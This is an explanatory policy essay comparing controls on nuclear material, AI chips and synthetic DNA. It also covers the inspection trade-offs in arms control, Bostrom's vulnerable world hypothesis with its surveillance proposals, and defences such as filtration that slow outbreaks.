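| **Stock from before controls** | Accounts are uncertain by at least 2% for plutonium and 4% for highly enriched uranium | Analysts have traced the owners of 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips | New US rules leave out machines already sold |
| **Is the input becoming unnecessary?** | No | Partly, because a given capability takes fewer chips each year | Partly, because scientists can alter DNA in other ways |

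A nuclear weapon takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, however small the plant that makes the material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compared computing power with nuclear material and noted that there had been no nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years, although the world had produced a good deal of nuclear power. Controls on the material may explain part of that record, but perhaps few terrorists have seriously tried. The controls are weak against a state that mines its own uranium and builds its own centrifuges, because it has no supplier who could refuse an order. Inspectors can also lose track of material they once counted, as they have with Iran's stockpile.

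The supply of AI chips is much narrower. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to the memory. Inspectors could therefore follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse transfers elsewhere and would halt production at any factory inspectors could not track. If tracking failed, they could stop production altogether, because so few factories exist.

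If every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. A lower compute threshold makes hidden sites harder to find, but it does not make chips harder to track from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect tracking to keep working after searches have failed. They think secret chip factories may eventually become feasible, as banned training runs come to need less advanced chips, but that the factories would still be easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

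Tracking would still have to become more accurate as the threshold fell. If growth continued at its earlier pace, the world's AI computing power rose by roughly 18 million H100-equivalents between March and December 2026. A violator would need to divert about one in 9,000 of these to get the 2,000 that could break a 10^25 ban in 90 days. Under a 10^24 ban, one in 90,000 would be enough. Inspectors can count chips exactly, which is an advantage over nuclear inspectors, whose measurements of uranium and plutonium always carry some error.

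Chips made before the controls began are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of untraced chips at roughly a million, enough for 500 clusters of 2,000. A hidden cluster also becomes more useful without any new chips. With the compute needed for a given result halving every eight months, in about 30 months the cluster could match a training run ten times too large for it today, even if a tenth of its chips failed every year.

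Koopmanschap and Barten left consumer graphics chips out of their analysis, although they expect some training to move to those chips. They also did not assess the legal and commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Sastry and colleagues suggested that controls on computing power may influence when and to whom a capability spreads, but not whether it does.

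Synthetic DNA is harder to control. Laboratories often order it from companies that make it from a digital sequence. These companies can compare the sequence with lists of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way however small the customer's laboratory is, which makes them attractive because the BACUS project suggested that small germ plants are very hard to detect.

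Many suppliers of synthetic DNA already screen orders voluntarily through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Jason Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, argues for compulsory rules even though his company sells synthetic DNA. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win customers from those that screen.

The US government made screening compulsory for part of the market on 5 November 2026. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and desktop synthesis machines from approved suppliers, which must screen orders and verify customers. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days.

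Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but noted that it leaves out everyone without federal money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University added that it applies only in the United States and only to new machines, and that DNA can be modified without synthesising it from scratch. The agency that must carry out the policy has not received matching funds.

Congress could extend the rules to other buyers. A Senate bill from January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis suppliers screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the text needed to close the gap already exists. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that an American law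 would also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their access to the American market, but she warns of gridlock in Congress and of companies gaining too much influence over their own regulation.

Even universal screening would miss some dangerous orders. Gammack expects AI to produce sequences that keep a harmful function without resembling anything on the lists, so suppliers will need better screening methods as well as stricter rules.

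### Inspections and the secrets they expose

Where sensors cannot show what is in a building, its owner can let inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why governments seldom agree to inspected limits on weapons, which would save both sides money. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but a state could remove that fear by opening its territory.

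Coe and Vaynman argue that an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A workable agreement has to expose cheating without making the inspected state too vulnerable, and sometimes no level of access can do both.

They built a model in which one state could arm in secret and the other rewards it for not doing so. Leaving out the discount that both sides apply to the future, an agreement without inspections can hold only if

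[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects the effort. S is the largest reward the other side could offer for compliance, G is what the cheater gains by becoming armed instead of being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

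With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 1, G = 6 and k = 0.2, such an agreement holds only if the chance of detection is at least a third. If new technology cuts k, the cost of trying, to 0.05, the chance has to be at least a half. A cheaper programme is therefore more tempting, and if it is also smaller, outsiders are less likely to detect it.

Inspections can raise the chance of detection. But the inspecting state also learns things that would help it in a war, and may then gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement.

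Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. The doubts that remained about its weapons contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared they would reveal its own weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

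These cases suggest that governments find it easiest to limit things that are large enough to see. The model may even be too optimistic about small facilities, because it assumes that states keeping the agreement never set off false alarms.

The trade-off is worse where civilian and military work share a site. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this trade-off for dual-use technology, including the anti-satellite weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union failed to ban. Daley applies the argument to AI, where an inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Better analysis software helps the inspector catch violations but also extracts more secrets from the same records. If the inspected state responds by sharing less, doubts remain, and opponents of the agreement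 can use them to demand more access.

Engineers might weaken the trade-off by designing equipment that discloses only whether a state is complying. Daley considers this unproven against a determined government. Scher and Thiergart describe one example, a chip that proves roughly where it is by replying to servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. Inspectors would not have to enter the building, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

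Jane Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

### Giving states less reason to build weapons

Kemp concluded from the history of centrifuges that controlling technology cannot be the main defence against the spread of nuclear weapons, because today's controls would not have stopped past programmes. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he recommended addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons. Diplomacy can reduce the security threats that lead some states to seek a bomb, and other countries can try to make seeking one shameful for states that want it for prestige.

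The best evidence for Kemp's view is that most countries with centrifuge technology have not built nuclear weapons. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but did not build bombs. Kemp thinks that such states value their economic and security ties with countries that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, and that international norms also hold them back.

Diplomacy has the least influence over the states that cause the most concern. Kemp names North Korea, which has few foreign ties, and Iran, which feels it has made enemies of the superpowers. Chemical weapons are a doubtful precedent for a strong norm. Kemp cites them because the few dictators who built them were shunned and lost power, but the United States and the Soviet Union also built large chemical arsenals. The Soviet Union then built its vast germ-weapons programme after signing a treaty against such weapons. A state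 that gives up the idea of a bomb may also keep the ability to make one, and its motives can change.

Defenders of export controls can reply that delay is valuable even if a state eventually succeeds, because a longer programme is more likely to be discovered. If a secret programme's yearly exposure is 0.2, it has a 63 per cent chance of discovery over five years. If controls add three years, the chance rises to 80 per cent. Controls also create warning signs, because a state looking for a restricted part has to approach suppliers or smugglers, who may keep records or talk.

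Kemp's history gives more reason to doubt that controls can stop a capable state than to doubt that they can slow one. He concedes that Libya, and possibly Iraq, struggled because their institutions could not run a research programme well, and that barriers to technology can make such problems worse. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, calls Kemp's article well researched but doubts that it will settle a dispute that has divided American nuclear experts since 1945.

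### Watching everyone

Diplomats can try to change the motives of a few governments, but not those of everyone who might want to cause a disaster. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world in which individuals could easily make a nuclear bomb from just glass, metal and a battery. Inspectors in that world would have no enrichment plants to find and no scarce material to control.

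His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. For weapons that individuals could use, the argument runs as follows:

1. Technological development continues.
2. It eventually produces a capability so destructive and so easy to use that a few people could devastate civilisation.
3. Some people would use it, even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they include more than one person in a million.
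4. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from carrying out illegal acts, and have no reliable way to cooperate when vital interests are at stake.
5. Devastation is therefore extremely likely unless states gain these abilities.

Devastation here means that at least 15 per cent of the world's people die, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

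Bostrom then asks what could protect such a world. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would make the same discovery. Controls on materials would fail if the materials were already widely available, and punishment would not deter people who did not care what happened to them. He concludes that states would have to catch people while they were still preparing an attack, and that every state would have to take part because one that refused could become a haven for attackers.

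Bostrom illustrates what such controls might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers review what it flags. He calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output. The total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, roughly 40 per cent of the world's military spending in 2016. He argues that the system might have to exist before anyone needed it, because instructions for a new weapon could spread within days.

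Bostrom does not claim that such a system would be desirable overall. He suggests starting with narrower steps, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and better tracking of biological equipment.

Surveillance on this scale would have to be almost perfect. If one in a million of the world's eight billion people made one attempt each, there would be 8,000 attempts, and eight would succeed even if the system stopped 99.9 per cent. If the system also wrongly flagged one person in a million every day, officers would have 8,000 false alarms a day to investigate. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an online essay, adds that people who trusted the system would probably prepare less for its failure.

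The essay also casts doubt on the third premise. Few people want destruction for its own sake, and they are probably less capable than terrorists with a political goal, who might negotiate. But Aum Shinrikyo recruited university-trained scientists, so capable people do sometimes join such groups.

Abuse is an even more serious concern, because a government that can see everything its citizens do can use what it sees to stay in power. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and suggests that the surveillance system should operate only with the consent of several independent bodies. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk, since governments have caused many of the deadliest events in history by killing or starving their own people. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the danger that a response to a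 catastrophe does more harm than good.

Ćirković suggests in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that repression might also create more people who want to destroy civilisation. If surveillance doubled their number, the system would have to halve its failure rate to keep the risk the same. His main illustration is a character in a novel, so this is a hypothesis. He proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that researchers can avoid the most dangerous ones.

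Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether a surveillance system could stop catastrophes and still protect people's freedoms. He is encouraged that past surveillance systems had little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements to try, but he does not offer a design. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

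### Defences that need no warning

*Enlightenment values* also argues that most dangerous technologies have more than one remedy. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment, for example, could counter bioterrorism without anyone having to monitor every laboratory.

Some of these defences can work before anyone knows that an attack has happened. If each patient infects R other people on average, an outbreak shrinks once protection blocks more than 1 − 1/R of those infections, which is half of them if R is 2 and 80 per cent if R is 5. Better ventilation and air filters could provide part of that protection from the first day. They would also reduce ordinary illness, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

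The main objection to relying on defences is that attacking may be easier. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have the advantage in biology, because cures take a long time to develop while pathogens spread by themselves. Operators of power grids and similar systems can also leave known software flaws unrepaired for years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a pessimistic assessment because defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. Bostrom thinks there may never be a protective technology against nuclear weapons.

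In biology, defences already in place, such as filters and masks, can at least slow an outbreak while a vaccine is developed. Suppose an outbreak starts with 10 cases and doubles every five days. After 100 days there would be about 10 million new cases per doubling period, and a vaccine that took 100 days to develop would come too late. If filters and masks stretched the doubling time to 20 days, there would be 320 new cases per doubling period.

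Controls on AI chips could give defenders more time in a similar way. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that the developers with the most computing power will probably discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives others a chance to prepare. If a capability takes 10^27 operations when a large developer discovers it, and the requirement halves every eight months, about four and a half years will pass before a cluster of 2,000 H100s can reproduce it in 90 days. Defenders would have less time if someone published or stole the original model's weights.
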